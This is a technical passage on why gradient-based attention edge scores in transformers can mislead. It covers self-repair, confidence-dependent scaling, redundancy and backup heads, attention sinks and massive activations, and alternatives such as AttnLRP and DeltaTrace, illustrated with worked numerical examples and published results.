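The new output is exact, so the only approximation is in how the rest of the model responds to it. The edge score uses g · v(j) by itself, whereas this formula compares it with g · o, the head's weighted average. Suppose three sources have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and g · v(j) is 1 for all of them. Their edge scores equal their weights, but removing any one source changes nothing, because the other two take over its weight and have the same g · v(j).

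In the earlier film-review example, renormalising changes the picture most for the word that seemed least important.

| Source | Edge score | Change in loss, other weights fixed | Change in loss, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sentiment" | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| "Positive" | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| "Negative" | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.23 |

The value vector of "Sentiment" hardly affects the answer, but the word receives 60% of the head's attention. Removing the word multiplies the attention weights on the two labels by 2.5, which affects the answer almost as much as removing "Negative" does.

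One warning sign is a row whose edge scores are nearly proportional to its attention weights. In such a row, g · v(j) is about the same for every source, so the head adds much the same thing wherever it attends. For a cut before the softmax, the renormalised formula corrects this without an extra pass through the model. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) derive the gradient with respect to the match score before the softmax in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. This gradient is A(j) × (g · v(j) − g · o), and dividing it by 1 − A(j) and reversing the sign gives the formula above.

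However, the renormalised formula can make important sources look unimportant when it is applied to one link at a time. Suppose the weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and g · v(j) is 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two sources changes the target by only −0.08, but removing both changes it by −0.90. The joint effect of removing a set of sources is the sum of A(j) × (g · v(j) − g · o) over the set, divided by 1 minus the set's total weight, with the sign reversed. In this example, that gives −0.09 / 0.10 = −0.90.

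Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and looked for it in language models with one to nine billion parameters. Among the most important 1% of attention weights, they counted cases in which several sources had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients. They found such cases in every input, averaging between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

Self-repair also affects edge scores in earlier layers. A link in layer 5 may matter because it changes where a head in layer 20 attends. Its gradient passes back through the softmax in layer 20, and shrinks if the competing sources there supply the same information. Edin and colleagues flatten the softmax during the backward pass, which brings less similar sources into the comparison and keeps the gradient from vanishing. This usually contributed the least of the three corrections they combined. With Llama 3.2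 1B on yes-or-no questions, removing it lowered one measure of faithfulness from 0.69 to 0.68, while removing either of the others lowered it to 0.36 or 0.45.

### Scores that shrink as the model grows confident

If the target is the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, its slope with respect to that token's logit is −(1 − p). This slope is −0.5 when p is 0.5 and −0.01 when p is 0.99. When only two tokens have a significant probability, every edge score in the model contains this factor. A link that raises the correct token's logit by 2 relative to the other token's therefore scores about −1 in the first case and −0.02 in the second, although it has the same effect on the logits.

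Comparing raw scores for right and wrong answers partly compares the model's confidence. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 when it answers correctly and 0.2 when it doesn't. With the correct token's loss as the target, identical flow looks eight times as strong in the wrong answers. Confidence also skews averages over prompts. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 on 90 prompts and 0.5 on 10 others, the 10 uncertain prompts contribute about 85% of the average.

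Dividing each row by its total cancels any factor that all its scores share, so it removes the effect of confidence when confidence scales every score in the row equally. With more than two candidates, confidence isn't always a single shared factor, because the gradient weights each rival by its probability. If the main rival to "Positive" is "Negative" in one prompt and a line break in another, the normalised scores describe different contrasts and still aren't comparable. Normalising also can't recover information lost to rounding. In float16, numbers below about 0.00000003 become zero, so for a very confident answer some rows may contain little besides rounding error.

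A better remedy is to change the target to one that doesn't flatten as the model grows confident, such as the difference between two logits. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that this difference depends on the choice of rival token, which may be arbitrary when several continuations are plausible. Another option is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which compares the correct token with all its rivals together. Dividing the loss scores by 1 − p and reversing their signs gives the log-odds scores without another backward pass. To see whether a result is due to confidence, one can plot each prompt's total absolute score against 1 − p.

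### Slopes that miss large changes

High confidence also makes the score a poor estimate of the effect of cutting a link. Suppose the correct token's logit is 4.6 higher than its only rival's, which gives the token a probability of 0.99, and one link supplies the whole difference. The link's score is −0.046. Cutting the link lowers the probability to 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.68, about 15 times the estimate.

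Using the logit difference as the target would fix this example, but the same flattening happens in the softmaxes inside later attention layers, and no choice of target removes it there. Suppose a later head splits its attention between two sources, and one gets a weight of 0.99 because its match score is 4.6 higher. If an earlier link contributes 6 to that match score, removing the link changes the lead to −1.4 and lowers the weight to 0.20, a fall of 0.79. The slope at the current point is only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so the fall estimated from the slope is 6 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.06.

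Weights near zero are equally misleading. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small weight α becomes large only after its match score has risen by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. A slope measured at the starting point does not capture this later increase.

Kramár and colleagues found many errors of this kind in Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used gradients to estimate the effect of replacing individual queries, keys and other components with those from a different prompt, then compared the estimates with real replacements. Many queries and keys with large effects ranked low in the estimates, often ones whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot. To correct this, they recomputed the attention weights after each replacement and multiplied the actual changes by the gradients with respect to those weights, which the edge score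 also uses. Doing this for all queries and keys took less compute than two forward passes. It only corrects the softmax that the query or key feeds into directly, so softmaxes in later layers can still cause errors.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how large the errors are in models of up to nine billion parameters. They replaced the outputs of parts of the model, such as attention heads, with the outputs from an altered prompt. For the five parts with the largest real effects, they expressed the average error of the gradient estimate as a percentage of the range of real effects. They also tried adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope changes, in one step or five smaller ones. The table shows the errors for Llama 3.1 8B.

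| Task | Slope only (%) | Second-order, one step (%) | Second-order, five steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Choosing a larger number | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The correction worked well on the first two tasks but barely helped on the third. In Pythia 410M, a single step of the correction raised the error on the name task from 22% to 47%, because the change was too large for a second-order estimate. Using five steps lowered the error to 18%.

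Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the change. A correction based only on the curvature at the altered part produced errors above 750%, so inspecting only the operation next to the link isn't enough.

A second-order term that is large relative to the first-order estimate can be a warning that the estimate is wrong. In Pythia 410M, a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all the parts tested, and only about a third of the flagged parts were that far off. In GPT-2, the ratio correctly flagged a head that ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by its slope.

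Integrated gradients, another remedy, replaces the slope at the current weight with the average slope on the way from zero to that weight. For a single link with weight a,

a × average of L′ between 0 and a = L(a) − L(0)

which is exactly the effect of cutting the link with the other weights fixed. In the example with a lead of 4.6, averaging the slopes at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the link's full strength gives a rise of 0.675, compared with the true 0.683.

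The computation grows quickly if every link needs its own series of slopes. For heads alone, Zhang and Wang estimate that it takes about 25 days on one graphics processor per task for models of eight billion parameters or more. *Self-Attention Attribution*, the 2020 method for scoring links between tokens, avoids this by scaling down all the weights in a layer together. The scores then add up to the effect of removing all those weights, but a link's own score no longer equals the effect of cutting it alone. Integrated gradients is also not always the most reliable choice. In Ding and Koehn's test on nouns and verbs, it passed 73% of the time for the transformer, better than plain gradients but worse than averaging gradients over noisy inputs.

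One can also run the model on two versions of the prompt and divide the change in each operation's output by the change in its input. In the attention example above, this finite-difference slope is 0.79 / 6 ≈ 0.13 instead of 0.0099. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) carries slopes like this back through a whole model. These slopes are valid only for the two runs that produced them, so a different comparison prompt gives different scores.

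How much these errors matter depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with real replacements in two models that control robots. The rank correlation was 0.97 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.10 in π0.5. Kramár and colleagues still found that plain gradients located the important parts of Pythia with less compute than the other fast methods they tried, such as replacing random groups of parts.

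### Lost signs

An unsigned map shows which links are strong but not whether they support or oppose the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They removed the highest-scoring word or image region from each input and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score's sign implied. The table gives the share of inputs for which it moved the wrong way.

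| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

Taking the absolute value of the gradient doesn't change which item ranks first. So the third row shows how often the top item worked against the model's answer, which was 15% of the time for reviews and 25% for images. Someone reading an unsigned map would have mistaken those items for reasons behind the answer.

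The text models were older recurrent and convolutional networks, and the signs became less reliable with more layers. The 2% and 3% error rates are therefore probably too low for a deep language model.

Some parts of language models make the answer less likely. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied heads in GPT-2 that attend to a word and make the model less likely to repeat it. On an unsigned map, a link from the answer position to the correct word looks the same whether the head promotes or suppresses that word.

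Xu and colleagues dropped the signs in their maps of reasoning steps because positive and negative scores could cancel when averaged within a step. Pooling positive and negative scores separately prevents this cancellation and keeps the signs, with no additional passes through the model. For links with scores of −0.4, 0.3 and −0.1, the absolute total is 0.8 and the signed total is −0.2, but separate totals of 0.3 and −0.5 show how much support and opposition there was.

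Signs also affect how methods compare. On a benchmark measure that keeps signs, Edin and colleagues' corrected gradients clearly beat a version of integrated gradients, averaging 2.13 against 1.56. On the benchmark's other measure, which uses absolute values, the two were about equal. The advantage may therefore come from distinguishing support from opposition more accurately, and it would be lost in an unsigned map.

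### Redundancy

A gradient measures the effect of one small change while everything else stays fixed. Suppose two links carry the same information, and either one alone supplies enough for the answer. Changing either link slightly does nothing, so both score zero. Cutting either one alone also does nothing, so the single cuts agree with the score, but these results are misleading because cutting both links destroys the answer.

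*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared the gradient size of attention heads and MLP blocks with the effect of removing them. The models were small transformers trained from scratch to reverse or sort lists of numbers, each with four layers, 16 attention heads and four MLP blocks in total. Ye replaced each head's or block's output with its average and measured the loss of accuracy on lists longer than those in training. The rank correlation between gradient size and this loss averaged 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across individual models.

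In the sorting models, Ye then examined the parts that ranked much higher by gradient than by removal. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing them jointly lowered it by 43.8 points, or 14 times as much. Some of that ratio reflects the number of parts removed. There were three or four such heads per model on average, so if the joint removals included all of them, their single effects would add up to roughly 11 points. The actual drop would be about four times that, which still indicates redundancy. Ye compares joint with single removals only for these parts, so it's unclear how unusual that excess is.

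These results concern gradients of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, which measure how much a small change in training would affect the loss. Edge scores instead use gradients with respect to attention weights, so we can't infer the accuracy of edge scores from Ye's correlations. Ye leaves pretrained language models to future work.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported a related problem in pretrained models. When one attention layer is removed, another can compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and might be expected to make it develop backups.

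*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation for single heads in several model families on ordinary text. It compared how much a head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how much the logit falls when the head's output is replaced with its output on unrelated text. If a head adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. The compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from the rescaling step before the output, because removing a head's contribution usually shortens the final state vector, and the rescaling then enlarges what remains.

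When later layers compensate for a head by cancelling most of its direct effect, an error in estimating the cancellation can badly distort the gradient estimate of the total effect, even if the response is nearly linear. Suppose a head adds 0.50 directly and later layers cancel 0.40 of it, leaving a real effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the cancellation by a quarter, the estimated effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute results. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so this takes 48 backward passes.

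*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradients can find backup heads in a pretrained model, GPT-2 small. In the prompts, John gives a drink to Mary and the model must supply her name. Earlier research had identified three heads that write the name and eight backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups took over. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each one separately, added together.

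Gradient scores from the intact model separated the backups poorly from other heads, with AUC-ROC values from 0.58 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup that is completely inactive in the intact model can have the same output, gradient and removal effect as a head that does nothing, so no score based on those three quantities could separate them.

The remedy was to measure each head's removal effect twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, and look for heads whose effect grew. This raised the AUC-ROC to 0.94. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 0.40, so the result depended on removing the right heads. Comparing gradient scores before and after the removal worked almost as well. The same idea should carry over to edge scores, where one could cut the strongest links, recompute all the scores,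 and see which have grown. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it can only find backups for links already identified.

Group effects can also arise without redundancy, when many small contributions add up, and gradients handle such simple addition well. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed groups of heads that make image-reading models answer from prior knowledge instead of from the picture. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing all 21 such heads changed some answers, and for 85.5% of these, removing any one head did not change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. Single removals still reduced the original answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7, which is consistent with small contributions adding up. Because counting changed answers can't distinguish addition from redundancy, one should compare the group's effect on the logit difference with the sum of the single effects.

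## Errors that come from picturing the model as a graph of attention links

Even if every edge score exactly equalled the effect of cutting its link, the graph could still mislead, because it shows only attention links and because adding up or averaging those links distorts the picture further.

### Attention sinks

In a plot of attention weights, the most obvious hub is often a token with little meaning. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that BERT's heads often give more than half of their attention to special tokens, such as the separator. Xiao and colleagues (2023) described a similar pattern in large language models, usually at the first token, and called it an attention sink.

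Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, explain how a token can receive so much attention and contribute so little. A head's weights have to sum to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to add. Models learn to give the first token a value vector close to zero and put the spare attention there. The sink then works like a volume control:

head output ≈ (1 − weight on the sink) × weighted average of the other value vectors

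If a head gives an attention weight of 0.90 to the first token, 0.06 to "warm" and 0.04 to "funny", the 0.90 means the head is nearly switched off at this position. Its output is a tenth of what it would be with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two words alone.

Edge scores are usually small for such links because they include the value vector. But a sink's value vector isn't exactly zero. In the models that *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) examines, its median length was 5% to 30% of that of a typical value vector in the same head. Small scores can also add up over many readers. In one head, the signed scores of all the links that read position s, including its link to itself, sum to

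sum over t of A(t, s) × (g(t) · v(s)) = v(s) · (sum over t of A(t, s) × g(t))

The last bracket is the gradient of the target with respect to v(s). In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) found unusually large gradients at sinks, because every position that attends to the sink adds a gradient there. In models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the gradient at the first token's input to the attention block was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. If a sink's value vector were a tenth of the usual length and its gradient 50 times the usual size, its signed outflow could be up to five times an ordinary token's. They used the loss on every token in the text as the target, so the effect is probably smaller when the target is a single answer token.

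Some authors remove sinks before plotting because one very bright column makes everything else look dark. *Opening the Black Box* (2023), for example, hides BERT's special tokens and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. But rescaling can make a head that does almost nothing look fully active. In the example above, it would turn 0.06 and 0.04 into 0.6 and 0.4. It is safer to set the first token's column to zero in the plot, leave the other values unchanged and report how much was removed.

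Setting a sink's value vector to zero, while leaving the attention weights unchanged, tests whether the sink contributes anything. Fu and colleagues did this to the first token in two models. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks. "Strong-sink heads" are those that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention on average.

| Model | Unchanged | Zeroed in strong-sink heads | Zeroed in all heads |
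|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4 | 70.4 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.9 | 67.1 | 65.9 |

Fu and colleagues call the loss from zeroing the first token's value vector in all heads negligible, but the smaller model lost six points. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 75.4 to 50.3. The vector therefore seems dispensable only in the heads that attend most to the first token. In other heads it probably supplies a constant that the model has learned to rely on. It can't supply information about the rest of the prompt, because the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself. The first token's states are therefore the same in every prompt that begins with that token, which is a good reason to leave them out of a ranking of states.

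### Sinks that may carry information

Removing the first token doesn't always remove every attention sink. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) also found sinks at later positions, and those tokens can attend to the tokens before them.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in image models without a causal mask. In one large model, some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while others had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position that attended to them. Setting the short value vectors to zero changed little, but removing the attention to those sinks was much more disruptive. For the sinks with normal value vectors, both changes had large effects.

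The second kind meets the definition of a broadcasting state, but it may not broadcast anything about the particular input. Replacing such a sink's value vector with one from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value vector, so much of what these sinks send is apparently the same for every image. The same swap is a useful test in language models. If replacing a supposed hub's value vector with one from an unrelated prompt doesn't change the answer, the hub isn't passing on information that the answer depends on.

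Models that read both images and text give mixed results. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), removing the image sinks from four such models moved the most-attended image token into the region that the question was about for 16% to 72% of images, up from none. However, the region received no more attention than before, and accuracy changed by at most three points. The freed attention went to a sink in the text. In contrast, *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) found especially useful features in three image sinks, and a later text token brought image information into the text by attending to these sinks.

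### Very large activations

Sinks also often have a few hidden-state entries that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. Mingjie Sun and colleagues described these massive activations in 2024. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that Sun's team found the activations don't form if the attention blocks have explicit, learnable bias terms, which also suggests that the model uses the activations as constants.

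Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how these huge values arise in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP block in the second layer writes them, the residual connection carries them through the middle layers, and the MLP block in layer 31 of 32 cancels them. Almost any token produces them when it comes first. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt, which turns its state towards a direction that the MLP block amplifies. Full stops and line breaks can produce huge values in a similar way because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

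The rescaling before each attention block then removes most of what distinguished these tokens. For example, dividing the state (3000, 1, −2) by its length gives about (1, 0.0003, −0.0007). States with the same few huge entries therefore produce nearly identical keys, and heads with queries close to that shared key attend to these tokens by default.

Large activations are not necessary for sinks, however. Sun and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models with different designs. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and 46.0% of heads had sinks by their measure. Adding a rescaling step after each block reduced the largest activation to 520, but 44.7% of heads still had sinks. Chen and colleagues also suppressed large activations while keeping the sinks, by weakening the gradients that pass through the value vectors during training. They argue that large activations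 develop because these shrink the excess gradient at sinks. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) proposes that the purpose of sinks is to stop deep models from mixing the tokens' information too much.

Some newer models avoid first-token sinks. GPT-OSS adds a learned term to the softmax that absorbs spare attention, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1. Qwen3-Next has a gate that can reduce a head's output. A first token that ranks as a major hub in Llama 3 may therefore rank low in these models, even if they process the prompt similarly.

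Large activations also affect how to interpret a full stop. In the film-review prompt, the state at the full stop after "film" could hold a summary of the sentence, or it could be a second sink. Ferrando and Voita found that in Llama 2 7B, the first full stop in a text passed through most layers almost unchanged, and the model treated it like the start token when processing later tokens. This happened even when the full stop was part of "St. Thomas". If the full stop's state in the middle layers points in almost the same direction as the first token's after rescaling, the full stop probably isn't providing a summary there.

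### When activations and attention disagree

*When Graph Tokens Sink* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that looking for large activations can fail to identify hubs. It studied two graph-language models, which convert a network, such as papers and their citations, into tokens for a language model to read. In TEA-GLM, which uses five graph tokens, the largest activations were mostly at the first two, while the words of the question often attended more to the other three. In LLaGA, the two tokens with the largest activations were always padding, which fills unused places in the input. The token for the item the question was about was never among the outliers.

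They then removed the two tokens with the largest activations and, as a control, two random tokens without large activations. The table gives the scores for classifying items in three citation networks.

| Model and network | Nothing removed | Two largest removed | Two random others removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, Arxiv | 77.0 | 77.0 | 74.4 |
| LLaGA, Cora | 88.4 | 88.0 | 80.5 |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 94.6 | 95.0 | 89.2 |
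| TEA-GLM, Arxiv | 56.7 | 56.7 | 44.4 |
| TEA-GLM, Cora | 13.3 | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| TEA-GLM, PubMed | 83.7 | 83.7 | 83.4 |

The LLaGA results are unsurprising, since removing padding should do little harm. TEA-GLM's result on Arxiv is more informative because none of its five tokens is padding. Removing the two outliers did not lower its score, but removing two others lowered it by 12 points. On the other two networks, TEA-GLM hardly depended on any pair of graph tokens. Ranking positions separately by activation size, attention received and the effect of removal would show whether these measures also disagree in other models.

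### Changes that need no attention link

Every state at the answer position has zero outflow, because no later position attends to it. Yet the final state there completely determines the answer. Ranking states by outflow will therefore never identify that state, or the states from earlier layers at the same position.

MLP blocks cause a similar problem elsewhere in the prompt. Suppose a model is given "Beats Music is owned by", and the MLP blocks in layers 10 to 12 add the fact that Apple owns the company to the state of "Music". The graph would show "Music" attending to "Beats" in an early layer and the last position attending to "Music" in a late one. It would show nothing in between, although the state of "Music" contains the answer after layer 12 but not after layer 9. The graph also omits the MLP block that creates an attention sink's large activations, even though that block influences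 where hundreds of later tokens attend.

A ranking also misses states in the middle of a stretch where only the residual connection carries information forward. Such a state may have no inflow or outflow, but replacing it would destroy the information before anything could use it.

Graphs with MLP and residual edges, such as Ferrando and Voita's, show routes that a graph of attention links omits. In Llama 2 7B, their method gave high importance to the last layer's MLP block, which comes after every attention link in the model. *InTraVisTo* (2025) draws attention, MLP and residual contributions in one flow diagram. If a graph has only attention links, one can check it for missing routes by replacing the MLP output at a position with its average over other prompts, a few layers at a time, while holding the attention weights fixed. If the answer changes a lot but the position has weak attention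 links in those layers, the graph is missing an important route.

### A deep state no longer stands for its word

Each node is labeled with the word at its position, but a middle-layer state can also contain information from earlier words. A strong edge from the state at "Positive" could therefore carry the word's meaning, the tone of the review before it, or both. Abnar and Zuidema developed rollout and maximum flow partly because of this mixing. Those methods estimate which input tokens contributed to a state, but not which facts about those tokens the state holds.

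How much context a state has gathered can affect whether an edge from it helps or harms the answer. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used attention-times-gradient scores to study prompts with worked math examples. In one case, Llama 3 8B copied the number 160 from an example about jars of coins into its solution to an unrelated problem. The state for "160" had a strong edge to the model's output but had gathered little from the words around it, so it apparently passed on only the number. In two other cases, strong edges from states that had gathered more context did not lead to wrong answers.

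Yan and colleagues then blocked attention from the output position to tokens that seemed to have gathered little information from other tokens. They treated a token as isolated if its average attention to itself exceeded 1 divided by its position in the example. With this method, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, rose from 40.9% to 46.9%, or 15 more correct answers out of 254. The gain on a larger set of school math problems was less than one percentage point.

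Attention sinks can make this test produce a false positive. The threshold for the 20th token in an example is 0.05. If that token gives 0.92 of its attention to the first token of the prompt, 0.04 to itself and 0.04 to everything else, the test counts it as having gathered information, even though nearly all its attention went to a sink.

Activation patching can show what information an edge carries if one replaces only the value vector sent along that edge. In the film-review prompt, one could replace the value vector at "Positive" with one from a prompt that has a different review but the same label, and then with one from a prompt that has the same review but a different label. If only the second replacement changes the answer, the edge mainly carries the label. The attention weights should stay fixed during this test, because a state's contents can also affect how much attention it gets.

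### Position, group size and depth

Column sums are biased towards early tokens because more positions can read them. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each token's sum by the number of positions that can read it.

The correction works for attention that many tokens share but can hide a state that only the answer position uses. Suppose only the last colon attends to "Positive", with a score of 0.20, and it attends to the word just before the colon with a score of 0.05. Dividing each score by the number of later positions that can attend to the word, 22 for "Positive" and 1 for the other word, gives 0.009 and 0.05, which reverses their order. The original sum, the corrected value and the score into the answer position alone are all worth reporting. Another check is to move an example to a different place in the prompt and see whether its rank changes.

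Averaging scores over a group of links can also mislead, because adding weak links lowers the average even when the existing links don't change. Suppose a label word attends to ten words of a review, with two links scoring 0.10 and eight scoring 0.01. Their average is 0.028, which is higher than the average of a second group whose four links score 0.02 each. If we add ten filler words to the review, each with a score of 0.001, and no other score changes, the first group's average falls to 0.0145 and the second group now ranks higher.

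| | Review links: total | Review links: average | Second group: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without filler | 0.28 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| With filler | 0.29 | 0.0145 | 0.020 |

The review's average falls below the second group's, even though the label word receives slightly more from the review than before. Reporting the total and the strongest few links alongside the average would show why. Adding neutral filler on purpose directly tests whether a comparison between groups is stable.

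Group size and sinks may both have affected the results of Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), who studied image-reading models in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*. They averaged attention-times-gradient scores by group over 500 images and found a strong focus on the system prompt (the fixed instructions at the start) and little flow involving the image tokens. They took this as a sign that the models relied too much on language and too little on the image.

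The averages alone don't establish this. LLaVA-1.5, one of their models, represents an image with 576 tokens. Suppose that, for a word in the answer, each image token has a score of 0.0005, for a total of 0.288. In a 40-token system prompt, the first token has a score of 0.06 and the other 39 have 0.0005 each, for a total of about 0.08. The system prompt's average is then four times the image's, although its total is only about a quarter as large. Without the first token, the two averages are equal. Tang and colleagues' result would be more convincing if it held with the first token in a separate group, and for totals as well as averages.

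Tang and colleagues also changed the attention weights directly. They reduced attention to the system prompt in heads that focused on it, strengthened attention to selected image tokens and rescaled the weights. On questions about which objects are in a picture, LLaVA-1.5's F1 score rose from 81.5% to 89.6% in the easiest of three settings. This supports their claim that the model can make better use of the image. But reducing the weight on a sink and rescaling also increases the weights on all the other tokens the head attends to, so the gain doesn't show that the system prompt's text had been misleading the model.

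Averaging over layers can hide when a state received information and when it passed information on. In a four-layer model, one token might have an inflow of 0.2 in each of the first two layers and an outflow of 0.2 in each of the last two, while another has the outflow first and the inflow last. Both tokens have an average inflow of 0.1 and an average outflow of 0.1, but only the first could have passed on what it gathered, because the second token's outflow came before its inflow.

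Xu and colleagues average their step maps over all layers for an overview, but they also average the bottom and top quarters separately. They needed the separate averages to locate one pattern of failure in the early layers and another in the late ones. An average over all layers stays the same if the layers are shuffled, so it can't show that a state first aggregates information and then broadcasts it. Showing this requires plotting inflow and outflow layer by layer and finding that most of the inflow comes first.

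## Choosing between these scores and other ways of tracing influence

For a short prompt, you may not need to estimate influence, because you can patch every hidden state. GPT-2 XL has 1,584 of them on the film-review prompt, and patching each one in its own short run should take a few minutes on one graphics processor. A long reasoning trace can have about 200,000 states, and each run takes much longer, so methods that need less computation are useful at that scale. These methods differ in what they score, whether the scores have signs, and how well they handle long outputs.

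### When attention weights are close enough

Attention weights take the least computation of any substitute for edge scores. Yan and colleagues used edge scores, calculated separately for each token the model wrote, to diagnose mistakes in which stray information from the worked examples ended up in the solution. From a sample of 180 wrong answers, they estimated that such information caused about 60% of the errors. But their repair has to run while the model is writing, and a backward pass for every token would be too slow, so the repair uses attention weights instead.

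To justify the switch, they plotted both scores for a few right and wrong solutions, after setting the first token's attention to zero. The plots looked very similar, so they concluded that attention can stand in for the edge score. This is thin evidence, because they compared the plots by eye, without computing a correlation, and for each case showed only one layer where the pattern was pronounced.

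They also argue that a high edge score often means a high attention weight, because the weight is one of the score's two factors. Their repair mainly relies on this, since it looks for tokens that take in little from other tokens, and low attention usually means a low score. Ranking influential states by attention relies on the converse, that a high weight means a high score, which is often false. The first token is the obvious example of a high weight without a high score, which is why they had to remove it. Attention weights also have no sign, and in Liu, Li and colleagues' test they were a much worse guide to what supported the model's answer than attention times gradient.

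A reasonable compromise is to compute both attention and saliency scores on a few dozen prompts, leave out the first token, and check the rank correlation between the scores in each layer. If the correlation is high, attention is enough for the rest of the data, unless the question involves signs or a choice between two possible answers.

### Dividing up the logit with AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the chosen token's logit, divides it among the parts of the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. For example, if inputs of 2 and 1 add up to 3, they get two-thirds and one-third of the sum's share. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the shares in each layer add up to the logit.

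LRP differs from a gradient mainly at activation functions, the curves that MLP blocks apply to each number separately. LRP passes relevance through them unchanged. A gradient is multiplied by the slope of the curve, so where the curve is flat, everything below it gets a score near zero.

*AttnLRP* (2024) adds rules for the attention block, including its softmax. It scores hidden states as well as input tokens and takes about as much compute as one backward pass, so it is a direct alternative to gradient times hidden state. The code for the two methods is also similar. For example, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies AttnLRP to forecasting models, multiplies each input by a gradient computed with modified local rules.

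The shares don't always add up in practice. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers broke the conservation rule by ignoring positional encoding, the part of the model that represents word order.

Scoring long outputs takes a lot of compute and memory. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts one backward pass per response token and reports a measured memory use of 87 GB at about 3,000 tokens. A single pass should be enough for a signed total over the whole response, because the modified gradients of several targets add up just as ordinary gradients do. Separate scores for each response token still need separate passes.

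### Tracing through the reasoning with FlashTrace

Like Step-Saliency, many methods attribute the answer to the reasoning step it draws on directly and may miss the part of the question that was copied into that step. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) identifies this and slowness as general faults of older tools on long reasoning.

Its method, FlashTrace, treats the whole answer as one target and finds the reasoning tokens that contributed most to it. Those tokens become the weighted targets of the next round, and the process repeats back towards the question. The paper reports a speedup of more than 130 times over existing methods, and even one extra round made the scores more faithful. FlashTrace builds on the vector contributions in Information Flow Routes, so its scores measure how much a token contributed but not whether it supported or opposed the answer.

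### DeltaTrace and finite differences

DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, starts from a measured change instead of a slope. It runs the model twice on the same stored response, first with the original prompt and then with every prompt token under study replaced by the end-of-text token. The total to explain is the difference between the response's log-probabilities in the two runs.

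A backward pass then divides this total among the tokens, using finite-difference slopes between the two runs. For a product, such as an attention weight times a value, it uses the average of each factor over the two runs. If the weight rises from 0.2 in the masked run to 0.6 in the original, and the value rises from 1 to 3, the output rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a change of 1.6.

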